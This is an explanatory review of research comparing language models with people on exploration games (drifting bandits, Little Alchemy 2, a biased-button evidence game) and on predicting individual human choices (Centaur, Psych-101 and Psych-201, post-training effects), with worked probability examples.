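Small neural networks can also reach human scores in this game without exploring as people do. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* trained such networks on many games with drifting rewards, then tested them on those the 31 men had played. The best design matched human performance, but only the people had a positive uncertainty bonus. These networks had learned by acting and collecting rewards, so GPT-3's lack of directed exploration is not necessarily due to learning only by predicting text.

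### What the negative bonus may mean

All three algorithms also got a negative bonus, so a negative bonus does not prove that the models avoided machines they knew little about. The fit could be misleading in several ways.

The rule's repetition term covers only the last choice, but a player's habits can reach further back. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* found such longer habits in people and stronger ones in the networks. Leaving out the repetition bonus lowered the estimate of people's uncertainty bonus. Leaving out longer habits could similarly make a model look averse to uncertainty if it keeps returning to a machine it chose three or four rounds ago.

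Value and familiarity are also hard to separate in the drifting game because it has no forced choices like the Horizon task's. The same choice can be explained by a high value or by a dislike of uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues fitted value alone, b was 0.26 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.16 for people, so DeepSeek-R1 appeared less random. When they added both bonuses to the rule, its b fell to 0.14 while people's rose slightly to 0.17, so it appeared more random. The finding that reasoning models explore more at random in this game therefore depends on which rule is fitted.

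The size of the payoff noise is also uncertain. The recurrent-network study gives the variance of single payoffs as 16, which is 4 squared, while Zhang and colleagues give 4 for the same game. If their filter used a variance of 4, it treated each payoff as more informative than it really was, for both people and models. That could change the size of the fitted bonuses, but it probably doesn't explain why the bonuses have opposite signs for people and models.

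For people, there is independent evidence that the uncertainty bonus measures something real. When Chakroun and colleagues gave participants L-dopa, a drug that raises dopamine in the brain, the bonus fell while b and r did not change. Nobody has reported a comparable check on a language model. Zhang and colleagues accept that the rule may be wrong for models and treat the fitted values as a summary of behaviour.

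People also saw the game on a screen and had to remember the payoffs, while the models read the full record as text. Zhang and colleagues chose text because the models would have made errors reading screenshots.

The fits therefore provide no evidence that the models used directed exploration in the drifting game, but it is still unclear whether they actively avoided uncertain machines.

### A game of combining elements

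Bandit games have a handful of options, and knowledge of the world doesn't help the player. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a much more open game, Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything.

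The 29,493 human players found 42 elements on average within 500 attempts. With the same number of attempts, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found 9, the larger Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found 177. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human average.

The comparison favours the models, because people could stop when they liked. Nine in ten people made fewer than 500 attempts, and the average was about 159. Part of o1's lead may therefore come from making more attempts, and GPT-4o's shortfall is probably larger than it looks. Complete lists of working combinations are also easy to find online, so a high score could partly reflect memory.

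Pan and colleagues then tested two possible motives for choosing an element. One was uncertainty, measured as

√(log T / (n + 1))

where T is the number of attempts and n is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.1 and one used ten times scores 0.6. The other motive was empowerment, meaning the number of further discoveries that an element makes possible. For example, "human" can lead to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The empowerment of a pair is the chance that it works multiplied by the expected empowerment of the result.

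People's choices followed both uncertainty and empowerment. GPT-4o and the two Llama models hardly followed empowerment, while o1 gave both motives more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the non-reasoning models' choices appear more driven by uncertainty but had no clear effect on how much they followed empowerment.

This seems to contradict the bandit results, in which models without reasoning showed little or no directed exploration. The measure probably explains some of the difference, since the effect of temperature suggests that it also picks up random exploration. A player who keeps reusing a few favourite elements scores low on uncertainty, and adding random choices raises the score by spreading attempts over neglected elements.

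With instructions to reason in steps, check its past attempts and vary its combinations, GPT-4o found 43 elements, about as many as people did, but the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Do models decide too early?

To find out why the models ignored empowerment, Pan and colleagues examined the 80 layers that process Llama 3.1 70B's input in turn. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the layer's activity using many units, ideally with only a few active at a time. They then looked for the unit whose activity best matched each element's uncertainty, its empowerment or the model's choice.

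Uncertainty was clearest in layer 2, where the best unit's correlation with it was 0.73. The model's choice was easiest to predict from layer 1. Empowerment, or how many possibilities an element would open up, peaked only in layer 72, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers concluded that the model settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment, which is the "thinking too fast" in the paper's title.

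They also switched off individual units. The model gave even less weight to empowerment without the empowerment unit, and most of its answers were invalid without the uncertainty unit. Strengthening the units did not help either.

The evidence for an early decision is weaker than the title suggests. A correlation shows only where information is easy to read. The model produces its answer after the last layer, so information in layer 72 can still affect it. Switching off the empowerment unit in layer 72 changed the model's choices, which should not have happened if the model had already decided in layer 1. Layer 1 may correlate with the choice because early layers register how often an element has appeared, which helps predict whether the model will pick it again.

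In the smaller Llama, uncertainty peaked in layer 7, the choice in layer 15, and empowerment, again last, in layer 22. Switching off this model's empowerment unit had little effect.

Writing out reasoning might help because each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, so a result from a late layer for one word can influence the early layers for the next, but the researchers did not look inside a reasoning model to test this.

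In the version of their paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Pan and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote. They report that GPT-4o's reasoning was faster and less detailed, while DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly went over combinations and past attempts. More reasoning did not always produce a better choice. On its 200th attempt, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed a long list of earlier failures before combining city and water to try to make a port, which also failed.

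### The nearest tests of 2026 models

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated either study with people and 2026 models. The closest test, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had no human participants. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose batches of experiments in problems such as designing proteins and improving chemical reactions. After each batch, a program looked up the real result of each experiment, and the model then chose the next batch.

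The researchers used one statistical model to estimate the value and uncertainty of every candidate, then measured how much the two estimates each influenced the choices. The language models chose low-uncertainty candidates more often than any of the standard strategies did. Reasoning did not correct this, and models that reasoned stayed even closer to candidates already tested. The researchers measured this closeness by counting how many components differed between new candidates and old ones, so the result doesn't depend on a fitted choice rule.

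The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead them to rarer or more novel candidates. When Akke and colleagues gave the models a tool that estimated uncertainty, stronger intentions did tend to go with rarer or more novel candidates, though the models still explored less than the tool's own strategies.

Newer reasoning models also fall short of people in a game where gathering evidence earns no reward in itself. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models used evidence as well as people did but were worse at choosing what to observe.

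## Predicting individual human choices, 2024 to 2026

Researchers test how well a language model predicts individual people by giving it a record of one person's choices and having it assign a probability to each possible next choice. In 2025, a language model called Centaur, trained on millions of such choices, predicted people better than psychologists' theories did. Critics soon questioned what it had learned. Ordinary assistants predict people less accurately than the base models they come from, and the gap has widened.

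### Scoring a prediction

The usual score is the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, the model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and a lower average loss is better.

Suppose people choose option A 60% of the time and option B 40% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.60 has an average loss of

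0.6 × −ln 0.60 + 0.4 × −ln 0.40 = 0.67

A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has a loss near zero when people choose A and 4.61 when they choose B, for an average of 1.85.

| Probability given to A | Average loss | How often the favoured option is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | no favourite |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 60% |

The overconfident model favours the right option and still does much worse than a model that slightly favours the wrong one.

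If each person has a 60% chance of choosing A and a 40% chance of choosing B every time, no model can achieve an expected log loss below 0.67. But the same totals could come from a group in which 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. A model could then predict each person almost perfectly after seeing a few of their choices. The order of choices can also help with prediction. If someone repeats their last choice 85% of the time, a rule that assigns 85% probability to a repeat has a log loss of 0.42 without using any information about payoffs.

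### How Centaur was made

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They first collected Psych-101, a set of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The experiments include bandit games, gambles and memory tests. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what the person saw, chose and received.

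The researchers left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. They trained the new parameters on the transcripts for about five days, adjusting them only to predict the words that recorded a person's choice. They kept 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
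| A familiar planning game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the psychological models. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had built such a model.

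Some of these comparisons are less impressive than they look. In the three-option game, giving each option equal probability produces a loss of 1.10, so the psychological model that Centaur beat did little or no better than chance. The logic questions were based on the US law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format, chance would produce a loss of 1.61, slightly lower than Centaur's. Fine-tuning clearly improved Llama's predictions there, but they may still have been poor.

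Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the main comparison also puts the psychological models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person and test it on that person's remaining choices, but here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Centaur also had to predict the choices of new people, but it could adapt to each one because its input included their earlier choices.

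### When Centaur plays by itself

A model that predicts a person's choices well may still imitate that person poorly. Suppose someone chooses machine 1 for 50 rounds and machine 2 for the next 50. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it plays the game itself, it never switches machines. When a model predicts, it sees the person's actual choice after each round, which corrects any mistake, but when it plays, it has only its own earlier choices to build on.

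Binz and colleagues tested this by feeding Centaur's choices back into it. In the Horizon task, the model earned about as much as people did, 54.1 points compared with 52.8, and showed a similar amount of directed exploration. In the spaceship planning game, some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated whatever had been rewarded, and some did both, as people do.

Namazova and colleagues ran similar simulations and found much less resemblance. Their first game had two machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time and swapped odds after round 50. Across 32 runs, Centaur adapted only weakly on average. In some runs it stayed with the first machine throughout, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama predicted choices in this game less well than Centaur but adapted more clearly when it played. However, the comparison was with a simulated learner, so this result is better evidence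 of Centaur's failure to adapt than of how much it differs from people.

The second game was the Horizon task, with data from 31 people. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a simple learning rule did. When Centaur played the game itself, it did not behave differently in short and long games, although people do. It also did not choose the better machine more often as a game went on. This seems to contradict the earlier simulation. One team measured total reward and a fitted bonus for information, and the other measured how often Centaur picked the better machine at each point in the game. Nobody has shown whether this difference in measures explains the disagreement.

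Centaur did worst in a card-sorting game that had changing rules and was not in its training data. It made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. A model designed for the game predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

Other critics, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, tested Centaur for human limits and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reported in a *Science* news story that it recalled far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. The memory result is unsurprising, because the digits are still in the prompt when the model answers. Binz and colleagues had reported success in predicting response times, but they estimated the times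 from how uncertain Centaur's predictions were, on the principle that people take longer over harder choices, rather than asking Centaur for them.

### Removing the task from the prompt

If habits alone can predict many choices, Centaur might hardly be using the rest of the transcript. Xie and Zhu (2025) tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by separating the task description from the history of choices. Centaur still beat the psychological models when it was given no task description. In other tests, where it was given the task description but no history, it did worse than those models.

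Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the letters of the chosen options, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur beat the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when only the letters remained. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues and does not really understand the instructions.

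The false order is a questionable test because Centaur had to predict what a person would do next, and the transcript showed that person repeatedly pressing other keys. A careful human reader would also conclude that the person was ignoring the order. Removing the instructions leaves some doubt too, because a reader could still work out the game from the descriptions of each event and its payoff. The test with only the letters is stronger. It shows that in two of the tasks, the sequence of someone's choices was enough to predict the next one better than the theories did. A theory with no term for habit could predict less well here even if it described learning correctly.

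Centaur did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the removed information. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 to study how much models rely on such information. In about 30 experiments, they kept each person's choices but replaced the details of what the person saw and received with generic text. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and the models' predictions became worse than chance.

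Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the trials. The models' accuracy stayed the same when the trials were independent and changed when earlier answers determined what came next, as it should. These results make it unlikely that models trained this way rely on habits alone in most experiments. They are compatible with the earlier findings, which came from studies of only four experiments each. However, the results come from smaller relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself.

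A drop in accuracy after part of a prompt is removed is also hard to interpret. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) examined this with two bandit games and simulated players whose true decision rules were known. It reports that when researchers replaced the past rewards, the models that predicted choices best were not always those that reacted most like the process behind the choices. The size of the reaction depended on both the fitted model and the way the rewards were replaced. The 75.7% figure therefore does not measure how much people themselves rely on what they see and receive.

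Model size mattered little for predicting new people in familiar experiments. With enough added parameters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's copy of Centaur, which has 70 billion. They suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their theories could improve.

### The response to the critics

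The Centaur team does not seem to have published a formal reply, and it did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's study, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the criticism shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the broader research programme.

A 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published version toned down this claim, as Pirolli (2025) notes in *Not Even Wrong*. The harshest critics say that even a perfect predictor would not be a theory. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking, and that predicting behaviour does not explain it.

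*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an answer. Three members of the Centaur team and one of Namazova's coauthors helped write it. The paper accepts that Centaur differs from people in places but argues that the model can still help researchers find good theories. The researchers had AI agents propose theories of how people choose between two products, each described by up to five ratings of different reliability. The agents designed experiments to tell the theories apart, Centaur answered in place of human participants, and the agents rewrote whichever theory did worse. After 25 cycles, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people.

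According to the better of the two theories, people check the ratings from most to least reliable and stop when one difference stands out. If none does, they weigh all the ratings together. The theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 and 40 points for two classic theories. Theories that the same system had developed from human answers were off by about 13 points, but they had an advantage because those answers came from these ten experiments.

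Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator used this way only has to be right about the differences between competing theories. The result supports that, but the task avoided Centaur's known weaknesses. Each choice was independent and participants never learned whether they had chosen well, so Centaur had no learning to imitate and no sequence in which to get stuck. The researchers recommend switching to human participants when theories make similar predictions or when experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

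### Base models and assistants on Psych-201

Most researchers who use a language model in place of people use an ordinary assistant rather than a specialized model like Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared assistants and reasoning models with the base models they came from. They used Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, including studies of children and comparisons between countries.

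The models came from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people's choices better than the version with further training. The researchers report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to handle images.

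Fine-tuning on human choices gave Centaur an advantage of only d = 0.20 over Llama on Psych-101, an effect psychologists conventionally call small. If the two datasets are comparable, ordinary post-training worsens a model's predictions of human choices by roughly half as much as that specialised training improves them.

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so newer pretraining helped, but newer post-training removed more of the benefit. The gap appeared in every field and was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

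The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. The main comparison used plain transcripts, which might favour base models, but Binz and colleagues found that the assistants did even worse in the chat format designed for them. The reasoning models could not write out their reasoning, because the score is based on the probability of a response at a fixed place in a transcript. The study therefore shows the effect of reasoning training, not of extended reasoning. It also can't show how large the gap is in the leading commercial models, because their base versions are not public.

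Post-training can improve predictions of human choices. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on Psych-201 tasks it had not seen in training, with an average d of 0.28. However, Guiomar and colleagues found Centaur close to chance in a game in which players choose what evidence to gather.

Training on human choices also transfers less reliably than Centaur's result suggests. Oh and Gobet tested their fourteen models on 18 experiments from Psych-201. Only three beat the best model without this training, a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters, although all fourteen had beaten it on Psych-101. Model size mattered much more on the new experiments, where losses among the eight most directly comparable models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on the familiar ones.

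### More than overconfidence

Post-trained models tend to give one answer a very high probability, which greatly increases the loss. In the example with options A and B, raising the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.99 nearly triples the loss, even though A is still the model's most probable answer. If post-training only made models more certain in this way, their most probable answers would stay the same and match people's choices just as often.

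For experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues also counted how often people chose the option to which each model gave the highest probability. Post-trained models were less accurate on this measure too. So their top option sometimes differs from the base model's, and when it does, the base model's more often matches the person's choice. Greater certainty may still account for much of the gap in how well the models' probabilities fit human choices. Softening the post-trained models' probabilities to get the best fit would show how much, but the researchers do not report such a test.

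### Why CogBench pointed the other way

In 2024, Coda-Forno and colleagues reported that models trained on human feedback were 11.7% closer to people on CogBench. Their study measured something different from Psych-201, whose results seem to contradict theirs. CogBench compared each model's own play with the average person's, while on Psych-201 the model only predicts each response by a particular person.

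A model can match a group's average choices but predict individual choices badly. Suppose half of a group always chooses A and the other half always chooses B. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.50 matches the group's average exactly, but its log loss is 0.69 for every person, even though a few of each person's earlier choices would show which option they always choose.

CogBench also ran its models at temperature zero. A model that gives A a 60% probability and one that gives it 99% both choose A every time, so the benchmark can't detect overconfidence. And playing a game requires a model to follow instructions, which base models do less reliably. Predicting a response only requires a base model to continue a transcript, which is close to what it learned in training.

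The Psych-201 comparison is also better controlled, because each pair of models shares a base model, while the models in CogBench's two groups differed in size as well. The age of the models probably matters too. CogBench tested models from 2023 and earlier, and the gap on Psych-201 was still close to zero for Qwen2.

The measures sometimes agree, as with Centaur, which moved closer to people both on CogBench's ten measures and in its predictions. The 2024 result is therefore best read as a finding about how early assistants played on average, while Psych-201 is better evidence about which kind of model to use to predict people.

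### Personal details in the prompt

Researchers often try to make a model behave more like a human by describing the person it should imitate, a technique called persona prompting. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript that gave details such as the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores. The benefit ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02, which is practically zero. The details did not help even in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

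One likely reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices. After fifty rounds of a gambling game, someone's bets are better evidence of their willingness to take risks than their age is. Personal details might therefore help more when a model has no record of earlier choices, a possibility the study doesn't rule out.

In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) tried to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles described without numbers. One option, for example, might offer consistency but no surprisingly high rewards. About 31 people answered each of 1,000 such questions. The researchers had language models answer as ten invented characters based on a psychological theory, including a "Guardian" who is sensitive to gains and losses, and combined the answers to fit people's choices as closely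 as possible.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o directly on people's choices worked better. The fine-tuned model's predictions were typically off by about 11 percentage points. Some of that error was unavoidable because, with 31 people per question, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 9 points when opinion is evenly split, and by less when it is lopsided. For gambles with stated numbers, a combination of psychological theory and machine learning still predicted people's choices better than fine-tuned GPT-4o did.

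### Too little variation

People given the same information often choose differently, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha gave people and several leading language models the same decisions to make, according to *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The models were often as accurate as people, but their choices varied much less when they faced the same situation again. They also reacted more sharply than people to small changes in the situation.

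These two findings may have the same cause. Suppose a chooser picks between two jobs using the kind of equation that researchers fit to bandit games, in which a sharpness b sets how closely choices follow value. If b is 0.5 per dollar, raising one job's hourly pay from 50 cents below the point of indifference to 50 cents above it moves the chance of choosing that job from 44% to 56%. If b is 10, the same raise moves it from under 1% to over 99%. The chooser with the higher b is almost perfectly consistent at each wage, but the one-dollar raise reverses its choice.

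Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, found this pattern with real job offers. In an earlier field experiment, applicants to a call centre had chosen between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. The share of people choosing the flexible job rose gradually as its relative pay improved, whereas most language models switched abruptly from one job to the other.

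The study also tested ten decision models, a new kind of AI model that gives a probability for each option on a fixed list and writes no text. The four that scored highest on a general benchmark, which the researchers call frontier models, followed the gradual human curve more closely than any of the eight language models did.

Before comparing the curves, Saxena and colleagues removed the estimated effect of careless answers. Between 25% and 30% of the applicants seem to have chosen at random, while nearly all the AI models showed little or no carelessness. Without that correction, both kinds of model would have looked less like people.

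In a US survey, households said how they would change their spending if their earnings rose or fell by 10%. The researchers gave each model descriptions of 1,000 of these households and compared the overall spread of its answers with that of the households' answers, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect match. Spreading the answers evenly over the seven options scored 0.66. Six of the eight language models scored between 1.22 and 2.47, so they matched the population less well than an even spread did. The four frontier decision models did better than every language model.

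Language models did better on another measure, which is how often a model's answer is more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer. In economic games about fairness, trust and risk, they scored higher on this measure than the frontier decision models, and several also scored higher than people. But a model can outscore people by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of people choose A, a model that always chooses A wins 40% of the comparisons, because it wins whenever the person chose B. A second randomly chosen person wins only 24%, because that person must choose A while the first chooses B.

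The decision models' advantage applies to groups. Saxena and colleagues compared the overall spread of survey answers and did not check whether a model gave the right answer for each household. A model could match that spread perfectly and still assign the cautious answers to the wrong households, an error that the likelihood of individual choices would detect.

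## Separating the gathering of evidence from its use, 2026

Guiomar and colleagues designed a game that measures how well a player gathers evidence separately from how well the player uses it. The score in a bandit game can't separate the two. Observations earn nothing, and only the final answer counts. Models with extended reasoning gave the right answer about as often as people did, but they used their evidence better and gathered it worse.

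The study first appeared in February 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML listed it as a talk under the title *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*. In November the researchers revised it, using an exact calculation instead of a trained agent to represent the best possible player.

### The button game

The game has four buttons, A to D. One of them, picked at random, shows red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time. The other three show each colour half the time. In each round the player presses a button and sees a colour. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player guesses which button is biased, winning 100 points if right and losing 100 if wrong. The player knows these odds and the number of rounds in advance.

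The game also hides some of the buttons in each round. Each button is visible about half the time, and at least one is visible in every round. A player who wants to press A again may therefore have to wait.

Fifty people played in a one-hour competitive session, and Guiomar and colleagues analysed the 46 who finished all 100 games. Twenty-eight language models received the game as text, and each played at least 1,400 games in every condition. Eight of the models played both with little or no reasoning and with extended reasoning.

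### Why the favourite is the best button to test

Under Bayes' rule, each button starts with a weight of 1. A red multiplies the pressed button's weight by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A button's posterior probability is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. Greens are much more informative than reds, so one green cancels almost three reds.

Suppose the player presses A first and it shows red. A's posterior rises from 0.25 to 1.8/4.8, or 0.375, and each of the others falls to 0.208. If the game ended now, the player would name A and be right 37.5% of the time. With one press left, the player can test A again or try another button, such as B.

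| Second press | Colour | Chance of that colour | Best answer afterwards | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 65% | A | 51.9% |
| A | Green | 35% | B, C or D | 29.8% |
| B | Red | 58% | A or B | 32.1% |
| B | Green | 42% | A | 45.0% |

Pressing A gives an expected accuracy of 0.65 × 0.519 + 0.35 × 0.298 = 0.442. Pressing B gives 0.583 × 0.321 + 0.417 × 0.450 = 0.375, the same as before the press. A red from B only makes B as likely as A, and a green leaves A more likely, so naming A is still the best choice, or tied for best. But a green from A would lead the player to choose something else.

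If the first press of A shows green instead, A's posterior drops to 0.063 and the other three rise to 0.313 each. The player should then press one of those three, which raises expected accuracy to 0.438, whereas pressing A again would leave it at 0.313. In both cases the best press is the current favourite, meaning the visible button with the highest posterior.

Looking one press ahead could be misleading in a longer game, so Guiomar and colleagues worked backwards from the end. Let c be the record of reds and greens from each button. With no rounds left, the value V₀(c) of a record is the highest posterior it supports. With h rounds left, pressing button a is worth

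Q_h(c, a) = P(red) × V_{h−1}(c plus a red from a) + P(green) × V_{h−1}(c plus a green from a)

and V_h(c) is the value of the best visible button, averaged over the sets of buttons the game might show. For games of up to 15 rounds there are 490,314 possible records, few enough for a computer to work through in seconds.

The best possible player succeeds in 41.7% of two-round games, 62.8% of six-round games and 83.4% of fifteen-round games. The average over all lengths is 67.8%. A player who always presses the visible favourite matches the best possible player's success rate at every length, so this simple rule is optimal in this game.

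Pressing the favourite isn't optimal in every game of this kind. The researchers tried versions with three or four buttons and at most nine rounds, varying the strength of the bias and how often buttons were visible. In some versions the rule fell short of the best policy, but never by more than 0.23 percentage points.

The rule also means the player doesn't have to plan ahead. The player uses the same posterior to choose each press and to name the biased button at the end, so a player who can work out the answer can also work out which button to press next.

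### Two kinds of loss

To separate the two skills, Guiomar and colleagues asked how often a player would have been right if it had kept its own observations but always named the button with the highest posterior. This gives two differences:

sampling loss = success of the optimal player − success that the player's own evidence allowed

inference loss = success that the player's own evidence allowed − the player's actual success

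For example, in a two-round game with every button visible, the optimal player succeeds 44.0% of the time. A player who presses at random but always names the most probable button succeeds 39.8% of the time, so it has a sampling loss of 4.2 points and no inference loss. If that player sometimes named a less probable button and succeeded only 35% of the time, it would also have an inference loss of 4.8 points.

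The table shows the two losses, in percentage points, for people and for the eight models with extended reasoning. The last column is 67.8% minus both losses.

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.1 | 1.2 | 62.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 4.5 | 2.0 | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 4.5 | 60.5% |
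| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 2.5 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 59.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7 | 3.2 | 58.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 54.2% |
| Average of the eight models | 5.1 | 2.9 | 59.8% |

The models' average success rate is within a point of people's, but the two groups fell short mainly for different reasons. About four fifths of what people lost came from misusing evidence, while nearly two thirds of what the models lost came from gathering the wrong evidence. The difference is clearest in GPT-5, which used what it saw far better than people did but lost more than four times as much through its choice of observations.

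### What reasoning improved

With little or no reasoning, the same eight models succeeded less than half the time. On average, they lost 8.1 points to sampling and 13.9 to inference. Extended reasoning cut the sampling loss by 3.0 points and the inference loss by 10.9.

Part of the difference arises because the models had more to gain in inference, but reasoning also removed a larger share of the inference loss (nearly four fifths) than of the sampling loss (a little over a third). People's sampling loss was 1.5 points, which shows that the models still had room to improve at sampling.

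Not every model needed extended reasoning to use its evidence well. Claude Sonnet 4 lost only 3.0 points to inference without it. Grok 3 mini lost 1.7 points at its lower reasoning setting and 2.0 at its higher one, so it gained nothing from the extra reasoning. The other seven models improved by more than 10.9 points on average.

Reasoning also let the models benefit from longer games. When games lengthened from two rounds to fifteen, the optimal player's success rose by 41.7 points. Models with extended reasoning gained 40.0 points on average, those that reasoned briefly gained about 11, and those that answered immediately gained about 3.

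As another check on the sampling result, Guiomar and colleagues scored each press by dividing the posterior of the pressed button by that of the visible favourite. Pressing the favourite scores 1. After one red from A, pressing B when A is visible scores 0.208/0.375, or 0.56. Reasoning raised the models' average from 0.67 to 0.75, so they followed the evidence more but were still far from the optimal player's score of 1.

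Too little reasoning probably doesn't explain why gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, sampled badly. At high effort, it wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before each press, but only about 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer. If the amount of reasoning explained the gains, sampling should have improved most.

This makes a shortage of computation an unlikely explanation, at least for gpt-oss-20b, but it does not show that the extra tokens were useful. A model that can't identify informative observations could write at length and still choose badly. The researchers also compared token counts from one model with losses averaged over eight, so counts for each model would strengthen the comparison.

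### One game, press by press

An example game of fifteen rounds shows both problems. Button A was the biased one, and gpt-oss-20b received the same record of presses at low and high reasoning effort. The posteriors below follow from Bayes' rule.

| After round | Latest press | Posterior of A | Posterior of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | C, red | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 7 | A, red | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 8 | C, green | 0.42 | 0.49 |
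| 11 | C, green | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 14 | A, red | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 15 | A, green | 0.44 | 0.29 |

C showed red on its first four presses and was the strong favourite until it showed green twice. At low effort the model answered C and explained, "We saw C twice both RED." It had apparently stopped counting after the second round. At high effort it listed all fifteen rounds, counted the colours and answered A, which was correct.

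Even the longer answer compared the share of reds, 75% for A and 71% for C, instead of using Bayes' rule. That method can fail when the player has pressed one button much more than another. A button with one red in one press has a 100% share, but a button with six reds and one green is almost four times as likely to be the biased one. An earlier version of the paper includes a prompt with a question about which button had the highest ratio of red, which would encourage this mistake. The wording may therefore account for some of the measured inference loss, although the reasoning models had little of it.

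The recorded presses show how a player can test the favourite too little. After the first round, the player had a choice of two or more buttons nine times and pressed the visible favourite six times. In rounds 3, 7 and 9, the player pressed B, A and D, even though C was visible and far ahead each time. The average score for following the posterior was 0.72, between the models' averages with and without reasoning. Pressing A in round 7 was lucky, because A was the biased button. Its posterior was only 0.08 at the time, and pressing such a button usually wastes a round.

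### A model of memory, sharpness and bias

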